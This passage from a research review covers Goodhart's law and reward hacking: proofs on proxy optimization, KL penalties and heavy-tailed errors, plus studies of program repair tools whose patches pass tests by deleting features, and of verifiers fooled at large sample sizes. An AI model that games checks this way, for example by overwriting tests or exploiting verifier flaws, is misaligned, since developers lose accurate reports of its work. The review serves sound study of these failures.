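Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is related to KL divergence but grows much faster when a policy does things the base policy rarely does. Keeping only the best-scoring half of the base policy's outputs gives a χ² of 1, and keeping the best tenth gives 9.

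Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. Keeping the top half raises the average proxy score by 0.80 standard deviations, and by the theorem the true reward rises by at least 0.25. Keeping only the top tenth raises the proxy score by 1.76, but the lower bound on the change in true reward drops to −0.06. The true reward may well have risen further, but the theorem no longer rules out a fall, even though the checker and the source of the outputs are the same.

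The theorem measures divergence over the situations a policy reaches, whereas the usual penalty in language-model training compares the actions it takes. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly smaller doses looks almost identical to the base policy at each step, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. With the best action-based KL penalty, the true reward was −73.4 thousand, slightly below the base policy's.

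Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a different reference point, the value that results if nobody deploys an agent. If a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome falls below this point but is hardly a catastrophe. They therefore add a second, usually much lower reference point, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A failure is more catastrophic the closer its value is to this second point.

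### Larger spaces in program synthesis

So far the set of possible solutions has stayed fixed. Padhi and colleagues proved what happens when it grows in counterexample-guided synthesis. Some candidates in a grammar fit the examples but violate the specification, and they call the number of these the grammar's "potential for overfitting". If the examples are the checker and the specification is what the designer wants, this number is the size of the gap.

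Enlarging the grammar can never reduce the number of spurious candidates, because every spurious candidate in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one, where it still fits the examples and still violates the specification. This proof doesn't require the candidates to be programs, so the result holds for any fixed checker whenever one search space contains another.

The theorem is about the number of programs in the gap and doesn't determine the gap share. In the small language, eight programs sort and two pass by returning empty lists. If an extension adds 100 programs that sort and one that passes without sorting, the gap grows from two programs to three, but the gap share falls from 20% to under 3%. The count can also stay the same if the extension adds no spurious candidates.

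Padhi and colleagues also prove "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that a richer grammar makes some problems need more examples. Suppose a program takes one of three inputs and answers yes or no. There are eight such programs, counting programs that always give the same answers as one. A deterministic learner that sees at most one counterexample has seven possible histories, because it has seen either nothing or one of the three inputs with one of the two answers. It can propose at most seven programs across these histories. If the specification requires a program it never proposes, the learner fails whichever example the verifier picks. A different learner that proposed the required program first would succeed immediately.

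A related theorem shows that if a grammar can express enough different functions, there is some problem on which every set of examples of a given size leaves at least one spurious candidate. In the case of the eight programs, four fit any single example, so three of those are spurious if only one program is correct.

These theorems show only that a hard problem exists for each learner, and the problems people care about may be much easier. The versions for infinitely many inputs don't apply to ordinary programming languages. They require a grammar that expresses uncountably many functions, but there are only countably many programs written as finite strings of ordinary symbols.

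### What richer grammars cost in practice

To test whether this affects real tools, Padhi and colleagues ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems with six grammars, which ranged from simple equality tests to arbitrary integer arithmetic. Each problem asked for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true every time a loop repeats and helps prove the program correct. Each run was limited to 30 minutes.

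All five tools failed on some problems they could solve with a narrower grammar, and these failures became more common as the grammar grew. For example, when the grammar first allowed multiplication by a constant, CVC4 failed on 21 problems it had solved with a narrower grammar.

Spurious candidates explain only part of this. The team recorded every round of one tool, LoopInvGen, and compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. In 65% of the pairs, the tool was slower with the richer grammar. Of those slower runs, 67% took the same number of rounds, so the tool was mostly searching a bigger space. Another 27% took more rounds, as we would expect if the tool proposed more spurious candidates, and 6% took fewer.

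The clearest example is fib_19, the problem that took 19 rounds with one grammar and 88 with another. A loop counts x up from 0 to n, while y starts at m and rises only after x passes m. LoopInvGen has to find a condition that proves y ends up equal to n. It failed with equality tests alone. It took 0.32 seconds with Intervals, a grammar that adds comparisons such as "greater than", and 68 seconds with Peano, the grammar for arbitrary integer arithmetic.

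With Peano, the tool reached the same answer as with a mid-sized grammar that had needed 57 rounds. Along the way, it tried much stranger conditions, such as (m − n)(x − y) = 1, which happened to fit the examples collected so far but had little to do with how the loop works.

The verifier rejected all of these, but a tool that had only the examples would have accepted the first condition that fit them. Padhi and colleagues point out that their definition of overfitting does not cover such tools, because the examples are the whole specification and any program that fits them meets it. But the user still wants something in particular, and the definition can't be used to determine whether she got it.

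The same work suggests a way to search a large space more safely. The team ran one copy of a tool for each grammar in parallel and took the first solution that any copy found. Failures fell, and the tools tended to do better as richer grammars became available. The team also cites Inala and Singh, who studied a tool that learns only from examples. Widening its grammar in steps greatly reduced the number of examples it needed to find programs that worked on new data. Because a search may look through the narrow parts of a space first, the size of the largest space allowed is a poor guide to how far the search will stray.

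### How much information a safe score needs

The theorems so far don't show whether a capable search would end up in the gap. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, addresses this by bounding the information that a proxy must contain for an agent that maximizes it to stay safe.

The bound depends on a baseline, a threshold and an attainability. The baseline is the value the agent would produce by optimizing an arbitrary reward that has nothing to do with the designer's. The threshold is the lowest value that does not count as a catastrophe. Attainability is the chance that an agent trying to bring about a particular outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face, and the bound uses the most attainable outcome. In the simplest case, where each outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), the bound is

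bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × D(threshold, baseline)

D(p, q) = p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q. In the earlier example, p is the threshold, 0.5, and q is the baseline, 0.01, so D is 0.5 × 5.64 − 0.5 × 0.99, or about 2.33 bits. Dividing D by an attainability of one in a million gives the 2.3 million bits. The general theorem, which also covers graded rewards, adds a margin to the baseline that would lower this figure to about 1.1 million.

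The million comes from the proof for the simple case, which sorts all outcomes at random into a million groups. Circumstances determine which one group is attainable, and the designer must fix the proxy before she knows which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group, so for a 50% chance of safety, the top-scoring outcomes must be safe in half of the groups on average. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group. Because the groups are independent, information about one doesn't help with another, so the total number of bits needed grows in proportion to the number of groups.

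Supplying 2.3 million bits through comparisons alone would take a designer at least 2.3 million comparisons, because picking the better of two outcomes gives at most one bit. But a reward model built on a language model has also learned from human writing, much of it about what people want, and 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, is tiny compared with all that text.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They consider a coding agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the full record of future requests, data and logs. Specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how attainable such outcomes are.

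### Testing the independence assumption

The assumption that outcomes are independent can't be literally true. Two records of the coding agent's work might differ only in one timestamp, and then if one is safe, the other almost certainly is too. A designer can also usually rule out a huge number of bad outcomes with one sentence, such as "don't modify the tests".

The bound keeps the same form when outcomes that share a reward are grouped into cells, but attainability now means the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits.

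Under the opposite assumption, each cell contains a million outcomes, and each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then reach at least one outcome in a given cell 63% of the time, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits.

Real tasks lie somewhere between these cases. There are many ways to write a working sorter, and if circumstances rule out one, another will usually do, so sorting is closer to the 3.7-bit case. For a power grid, all the outcomes in which the lights stay on may depend on the same weather and equipment, which is closer to the original bound. Under the theorem, the danger therefore depends on a quantity that we would have to estimate separately for each task.

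The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of which outcomes are attainable. But people's surroundings partly shape what they want. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues mention that humans need oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there. This suggests that attainable outcomes are better for people than a random draw would be, at least while the agent keeps the world close to how it is now.

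Some experiments also suggest that a bad proxy may need only a small repair. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed reward and train a policy on it. They then collect preferences between that policy's behaviour and that of a trusted reference policy, and use them to learn a correction to the reward. The correction mostly lowers the reward for steps that the original overrated. They then repeat the process. On a set of standard reward-hacking tasks, this method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

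The preferences in these experiments came from a simulated judge that knew the true reward, so the results provide little evidence about human error. They also don't contradict the bound, because the proxy reward changes after each round of training. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only a proxy that the designer fixes in advance, and they name continual updating as one of the main ways to avoid the bound.

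### Limited optimization can still help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result about fixed proxies, called Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit will let the agent do better than it could with no information, provided the agent optimizes the proxy gently enough. The result requires only that some of the policies that look equally good in advance are in fact better than others.

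Here the agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best in advance. It then maximizes λ times the proxy score, minus the KL divergence from that starting point. At λ = 0 it ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it selects more strongly on the score.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. Making the multiple smaller reduces the information in the proxy to any level the designer can supply. When λ is close to zero, the noise averages out, and the average true value rises at a rate equal to the multiple times the variance of the true value among the starting policies. For example, two equally likely starting policies with true values of 0.4 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.01. With a multiple of 0.1, the average true value starts at 0.5 and initially rises by 0.001 per unit of λ.

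That is a small gain, and the theorem doesn't specify the λ at which to stop. It also relies on a convenient proxy, whose errors are pure noise and don't favor any particular kind of bad outcome. Even so, it rules out the strongest reading of the claim, that any additional optimization of an imperfect score must do harm. How long the improvement lasts depends largely on how the proxy's errors are distributed among the highest-scoring solutions.

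## Proofs about how true value moves as the score is pushed higher

A checker whose errors average out to zero will still overrate the winner of a search. Suppose three programs each have a true value of zero, and a graded checker adds a random error to each score, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85. With ten programs, the highest averages 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where a firm that always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed.

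Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the highest-scoring option's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value. That option scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option, which averages zero.

Choosing the top scorer can still be a good decision. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the top scorer is the best option 73% of the time, so it is worth at least 0.46 on average, against zero for a random pick. Its score is still 0.54 too high on average. (The original paper put this at 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) traced to a mistake in their simulation.)

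### Ordinary noise

To follow the true value as well as the score, we can write

score = true value + error

If both terms are independent and normal, meaning bell-shaped, Gao and colleagues show that

gain in true value = gain in score × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)]

on average, where Var is the variance, or squared standard deviation. With equal variances, half of any gain in score is real. If both variances are 1, the best of 1,000 candidates has an average score of about 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. For the best of ten, the two parts are about 1.1 each. Going from ten candidates to 1,000 doubles the overestimate, but it also doubles the true value. Even if the error has nine times the variance of the true value, best-of-1,000 still gains about 1.0 in true value.

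This is regressional Goodhart. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. It makes the score misleading, but if the errors are normally distributed, it is no reason to stop searching.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy estimate and pull it towards the value expected beforehand. If the errors and the true values have equal variance and the expected value is zero, this halves every score. The corrected scores are right on average even for the winner, but the same candidate still comes first unless some scores are noisier than others. Suppose program A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and program B scores 4 with an error variance of 3. If true values have a variance of 1, the corrected scores are 1.5 and 1.0, so A wins. Ben-Haim raises the practical difficulty that someone has to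 supply these probabilities.

### A rare flaw

Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the checker and gets a score of 10, which is higher than any other output will get in practice. These outputs are worth zero on average, the same as an output picked at random. The chance that best-of-n returns one of them is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Candidates | True value with no flaw | Chance of returning a flawed output | True value with the flaw |
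|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The true value peaks at about 150 candidates and then falls back to where it started. If the flawed outputs were harmful, it would fall further.

Before the search, the flaw is hard to detect. It lowers the correlation between score and true value only from 0.71 to 0.69, and a developer who inspects 300 random outputs has a 74% chance of seeing no flawed ones. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, in which the relationship between score and true value changes at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which depends on height differently near the ground than above a certain altitude.

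The true value can also recover. Suppose the flaw adds ten points to an output's usual score instead of fixing the score at 10. In a million draws, about 1,000 outputs have the flaw, and the better ones among them still tend to score higher. The winner is then worth about 2.3, as in a best-of-1,000 search with no flaw. So the true value rises, falls and rises again as the number of candidates grows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a curve of this shape in numerical work with a different error distribution, but couldn't prove that it occurs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on inference-time selection in which the true value, depending on the conditions, may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then rise.

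### Light and heavy tails

In the general case, the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied what happens when a search keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, and the threshold is then raised. One way to understand their results is to look at how much a higher true value helps an output pass. For errors that are independent of true value, the table shows the chance that an output worth 1 passes divided by the chance that an output worth 0 passes.

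| Distribution of the error | Threshold 2 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7.0 | 110 | 14,800 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x is x^−2.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, a good output's advantage over a worse one keeps growing as the threshold rises, because the slightly larger error that the worse output needs becomes relatively rarer. With exponential errors, the advantage stays constant. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average true value then levels off at 0.58 when the average error is 1, and at 0.90 when it is 0.1. With power-law errors, an output that passes a very high threshold almost always does so because of a huge error, so its true value hardly matters. The average true value rises from 0.5 without selection to 0.64 at a threshold of 2, then drops to 0.52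 at a threshold of 10 and keeps falling towards 0.5.

All three cases are regressional, since they involve only noise. Heavy-tailed error can undo the whole gain from search, but selection can push the average true value below its starting level only if the error depends on the true value. When the two are independent, as they are here, a better output is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

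True value can also have a heavy tail. If both tails follow power laws and the error has the thinner one, extreme scores come mostly from very good outputs, and the score predicts true value better as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thicker, score and true value eventually become negatively correlated among the outputs that pass. If it is thick enough, the average true value moves back towards its starting level as the threshold rises further. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes from these results that relative tail thickness is the main factor, but notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

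El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when errors are thick-tailed. By their rule, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal should be used to keep at least the top 49% of candidates. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But correlation alone can't set such a limit, because picking the best of 1,000 still helped in the example with normal errors, where the correlation was only 0.71.

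### What a KL penalty can prevent

In best-of-n, only the ranking matters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example with three outputs:

| Output | Probability | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Flawed | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The flawed output scores only 0.02 higher than the good one, but that is enough for the search to select it. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four or five, then drops to 0.47 with 100.

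Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the error matters as well. The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score / β), where β is the weight of the penalty. The flawed output overtakes the good one only if β is below about 0.006. If it scored a full point more than the good output, that threshold would be 0.31, fifty times as high.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, no limit on KL divergence from the original policy ensures that a higher score brings higher true value. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so that an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, compared with 0.6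 for best-of-4. If the policy instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average score still rises by at least 10, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. In both cases, nearly all outputs are the same as before, so the average true value barely changes.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might never find them. Training is unlikely to come across an output that the model produces once in a billion attempts, and Kwa and colleagues write that the result depends on how training proceeds. By contrast, they also prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it.

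To find out which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (pieces of text) with each of two real reward models, one based on the small language model Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random text.

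They then used an automated attack to search for sequences that Starling overrates. A policy that produced the best one it found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats, yet its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This is encouraging, but it covers two fairly small reward models, and a sample of 16,000 outputs would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million. They also measured scores rather than the errors themselves.

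### When the error depends on the true value

Light-tailed, independent errors should never make the true value fall, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall in their experiments with reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on answers that are too long, which are worse because of their length.

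They give an example of how little it takes to break the guarantee. True values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs worth between −1 and 1 get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get an exact score. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But at high enough thresholds, nearly everything that passes is a mediocre output with a lucky error, because an output that is truly worth 8 is far rarer. The average true value therefore can't keep growing. (Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0. It should be 1, since the better outputs in the middle group still need less luck to pass.)

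In the worst case, raising the score threshold makes the average true value of the selected outputs fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show this by constructing errors that average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but whose tails get thicker as outputs get worse. A checker can therefore pass the usual tests for bias and noise at every level of quality and still select very bad outputs when its score is pushed high enough.

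They also simulated a recommendation system whose designer underestimates how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value to users. The algorithm that scored highest on that measure had a true value of 986, while the best candidate had 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, and its errors come from one wrong assumption about the user.

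*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops the assumption of independence and compares the results with earlier ones. It sorts outcomes into four types. In the first, the score stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the "benign" case, the score's correlation with the goal fades to zero among the top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum. The goal stays below its maximum in the "weak" case and falls to its minimum in the "strong" case.

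In their summary of earlier work on independent errors, there is no Goodhart effect if the goal is heavy-tailed and the error light-tailed, a benign effect if both are light-tailed, and a weak effect if the goal is light-tailed and the error heavy-tailed. If both are heavy-tailed, the result depends on which tail is thicker.

Without assuming that goal and error are independent, Majka and El-Mhamdi have results only for a light-tailed goal. For an error that is also light-tailed, they prove that the effect stays benign when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. For a heavy-tailed error, they give an example in which the effect changes from weak to strong. Large errors in this example go with small true values, so selecting for high scores drives the goal to zero. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of the pattern for independent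 errors.

Their formula for the jointly normal case implies that each extra point of score changes the expected true value by the same amount, so the expected true value either rises throughout or falls throughout. If an experiment finds that it rises and then falls, jointly normal error cannot fully explain the result.

### Missing attributes

True value can also fall when the score contains no noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with limited resources, where the designer cares about several attributes but the proxy includes only some of them. In its example, a content recommender's true value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention.

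Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, while true value is the sum of those two plus diversity and well-being. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, so true value starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, true value rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls back to 16, with revenue and engagement at 7 and the other two at 1. The proxy reaches its maximum of 14.1 when diversity and well-being are at zero, and over that last 0.1-point gain, true value falls by 1.9 points.

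Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete proxy can push true value below any chosen level under two conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and every sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad. The second condition holds, roughly, if devoting more resources to an attribute brings diminishing returns. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a later proof by Wang and Huang that an agent under-invests in whatever its evaluation leaves out.

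The loss doesn't occur if the agent can hold the omitted attributes constant, but it would need to know what they are. The designer can also avoid the loss by repeatedly switching the proxy to the attributes that matter most at the moment, but then the checker is no longer fixed.

### Hitting a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the same rise and fall geometrically. In the earlier plot of policies, s is the chance of writing a working sorter and e is the chance of returning an empty list. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for a sorter and 1.2 for an empty list, perhaps because the empty list runs faster. Training starts at s = 0.20 and e = 0.10 and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first both chances rise, because sorters and empty lists are both replacing failed programs. When s reaches 0.52 and e reaches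 0.48, no failures remain. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace sorters with empty lists, so s falls to zero.

In larger problems, the set of policies is a many-sided solid, and training can hit several of its boundaries. The path turns at each one, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Such a drop is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small.

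Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That percentage depends on the mixtures they chose, but it shows that fully optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward fall.

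They also derive a stopping rule. The designer sets an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below the length of the proxy's reward vector times the sine of that limit. In the sorting example, the actual angle is about 50 degrees, and setting the limit there gives a cutoff of 1.2. The gain is 1.56 before the boundary and 0.14 after it, so training stops at the boundary. If the designer wrongly set the limit at 5 degrees, the cutoff would be 0.136 and training would continue until every output was an empty list.

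With a correct limit, the rule prevented every fall in the experiments. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall.

Even a small error in the reward can matter if an agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except that it also gives a small reward for a state that is only a means to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but then leaves the agent unable to act for 1,000 steps, while waiting in the intermediate state gives 5 per step. Pursuing the goal averages about 0.1 per step, so an agent that maximizes its average proxy reward never goes on to the goal.

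### Measuring which case applies

The outputs with the highest scores determine whether gains merely shrink or true value falls, and a random sample contains few of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, a developer would have to inspect about 3,000. Inspecting only the highest-scoring output from each batch requires far fewer judgments. In the example of the rare flaw, best-of-1,000 returns a flawed output 63% of the time, so a developer who generates five batches of 1,000 and carefully judges the five winners has a 99% chance of seeing the flaw.

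The developer can see which way true value is moving by judging larger samples of winners from best-of-10, best-of-100 and best-of-1,000. If true value rises more slowly than the score, ordinary noise alone may explain the difference. If true value drops below the average of unselected outputs, the error must depend on the true value, and a checker with less random noise may not help. The developer can also track things the score leaves out, such as a program's running time. If these get worse while the score barely rises, the search may be in the same position as the recommender near its maximum.

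These measurements don't cover causal and adversarial Goodhart, the other two kinds Manheim and Garrabrant list. In causal Goodhart, an action breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades by changing the records. A program that overwrites its test file does the same. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A more capable searcher may find such methods even if a weaker one never produced them, however many samples it drew.

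A good result at one level of selection doesn't guarantee a good result at a stricter one, even with the same searcher. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the error was usually tiny but had a thicker tail than the true value. True value began to fall only when the search kept about one candidate in four million.

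## Program searches in which accepted solutions were counted

Researchers in automatic program repair have counted how many of the solutions a checker accepts are correct. A repair tool starts with a buggy program and a test suite that includes at least one test the program fails. It generates small changes to the program, called patches, and runs the tests on each one. A patch is plausible if it passes every test, and correct if it also fixes the bug without breaking anything else. Patches that are plausible but incorrect fall in the test suite's gaps.

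Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted both kinds for 69 real bugs in eight open-source programs, including those that run Python and PHP code. They studied two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, which make the same kinds of edits but try them in different orders. Each tool ranks the program's statements by how closely they are tied to the failing tests, then edits the top-ranked ones, for example by tightening the condition of an if-statement or replacing one variable with another.

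They set up 16 search spaces for each bug, 1,104 in all, by varying how many statements the tools could edit and which edits they could make. For 45 of the 69 bugs, no space contained a correct patch. For the other 24, they ran both tools in every space, which took 768 runs of up to 12 hours each.

Correct patches were rare even for these 24 bugs. Fifteen had at most one correct patch in any search space, and none had more than four. Plausible patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common. In its standard search space, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for bugs outside PHP. Seven were correct, which gives a gap share of 99.7%.

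For PHP, the search found 285 plausible patches, of which 18 were correct, a gap share of 94%. Long and Rinard attribute the difference between PHP and the other programs to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the others have between 12 and 773. For three PHP bugs, every plausible patch was correct.

In these spaces, gap solutions far outnumbered intended ones, as the argument from numbers assumes. But the wrong patches must have been concentrated in some of the bugs, which the pooled figures don't show. If the gap share were 99.7% for every bug outside PHP, ten plausible patches picked at random would include a correct one less than 3% of the time. Yet Long and Rinard calculate that a developer who reviewed up to ten random patches per bug would find a correct one for an average of 2.1 of the nine non-PHP bugs that had plausible patches.

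### Wider search spaces

A repair tool normally stops at the first patch that passes. The table shows what that patch was for the 24 bugs when Prophet searched six of the spaces. The last column gives the gap share among these first patches.

| Search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | First patch correct | First patch wrong | Nothing passed in 12 hours | Gap share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
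| 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 37% |
| 200 statements (standard) | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 32% |
| 200 statements, more replacement values | 20 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 32% |
| 200 statements, more conditions | 19 | 11 | 11 | 2 | 50% |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 39% |
| 2,000 statements, more values and conditions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 65% |

The widest search space contained a correct patch for all 24 bugs, but Prophet found a correct patch first for only six of them, compared with 15 in the standard space.

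Adding more conditions shows the effect of the gap most clearly, because wrong repairs replaced four correct ones while the number of timeouts stayed the same and no further bugs became fixable. In the standard space, a new condition can only check whether a variable equals a constant. The extension adds "greater than", "less than" and comparisons between variables. If the tests reach a statement with only a few different values, many of these conditions will separate those values in the same way, and most will be wrong for other values. Outside PHP, plausible patches rose from 2,564 to 10,968, while correct ones fell from seven to six.

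When Prophet could edit 2,000 statements instead of 200, it also found four fewer correct repairs, this time because four more searches timed out. It had 11 or 12 times as many candidates to get through. The number of wrong first patches stayed at seven.

Widening the space didn't always make the results worse. Going from 100 statements to 200 produced three more correct repairs and no more wrong ones, and allowing more replacement values didn't change the results. This is consistent with Padhi and colleagues' theorem, under which the number of gap solutions can't fall but their share can. With only 24 bugs, a difference of one or two means little. The overall decline also appeared with SPR, which found a correct patch first for 11 bugs in the standard space and 7 in the widest.

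### Information from outside the tests

Outside PHP, wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, but Prophet's first plausible patch was still correct for five of the nine bugs. This is because Prophet learned from human developers' patches which kinds of change tend to be correct, and it tries those first. SPR instead orders patches by hand-written rules, such as trying changes to an existing if-condition first, and neither tool changes which patches the tests accept.

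Prophet's ordering of patches helped most where the tests were weak. A developer who reviewed up to ten of its patches per bug, in the order it found them, would get a correct repair for five bugs outside PHP, compared with 2.1 in random order. For PHP, which had stronger tests, the figures were 11 and 10.4.

This supports the objection that a raw count is a poor guide to what a search will return. Long and Rinard concluded from this that repair tools need information beyond the test suite to fix any but the most trivial bugs.

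### Patches that delete the feature

Earlier repair tools had little information of this kind. The best known was GenProg, which evolves patches through random edits and scores them by how many tests they pass. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for only two bugs.

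The problem came partly from test scripts that checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches produced the right outputs even on the test inputs.

Of the 110 GenProg patches that produced correct outputs on the test suite, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Long and Rinard counted five of the 110 as correct, so 95% passed the tests without fixing the bug correctly. Deletion works as an exploit when one test exposes a bug in a feature and few other tests use that feature. Some of the patches removed functionality that users would want, and others opened new security holes.

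Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali to see how far deletion alone could go. Kali can only remove code, force an if-statement to go one way, or insert an early return. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. GenProg's more elaborate search had mostly led it to the same simple edits, much as the argument from search effort predicts.

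Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, using repaired scripts and new tests that exposed the incorrect patches. This time GenProg produced no patches. According to Long and Rinard, this took at most two extra tests per bug.

These gaps were therefore easy to close once someone had seen the wrong patches, but closing them didn't lead to correct repairs. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained hardly any correct repairs. SPR's space had correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's space. When a search has almost no intended solutions to find, even a few false accepts produce a gap share close to 100%. GenProg's scoring may also have contributed, because most of the buggy programs failed just one test. A partial fix therefore scored no better than the original program, so the score couldn't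 guide the search toward a full fix.

### Sampling from language models

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, an early study of what happens when a checker picks from many answers by a language model, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one copy of GPT-3 to solve school mathematics problems and another, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. The verifier learned from 100 attempts at each training problem, each labelled only by whether its final answer was right.

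With 6-billion-parameter models, the share of test problems solved rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then started to fall. By the best-of-n formula, choosing among 400 solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5 nats. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" grows with the size of the search.

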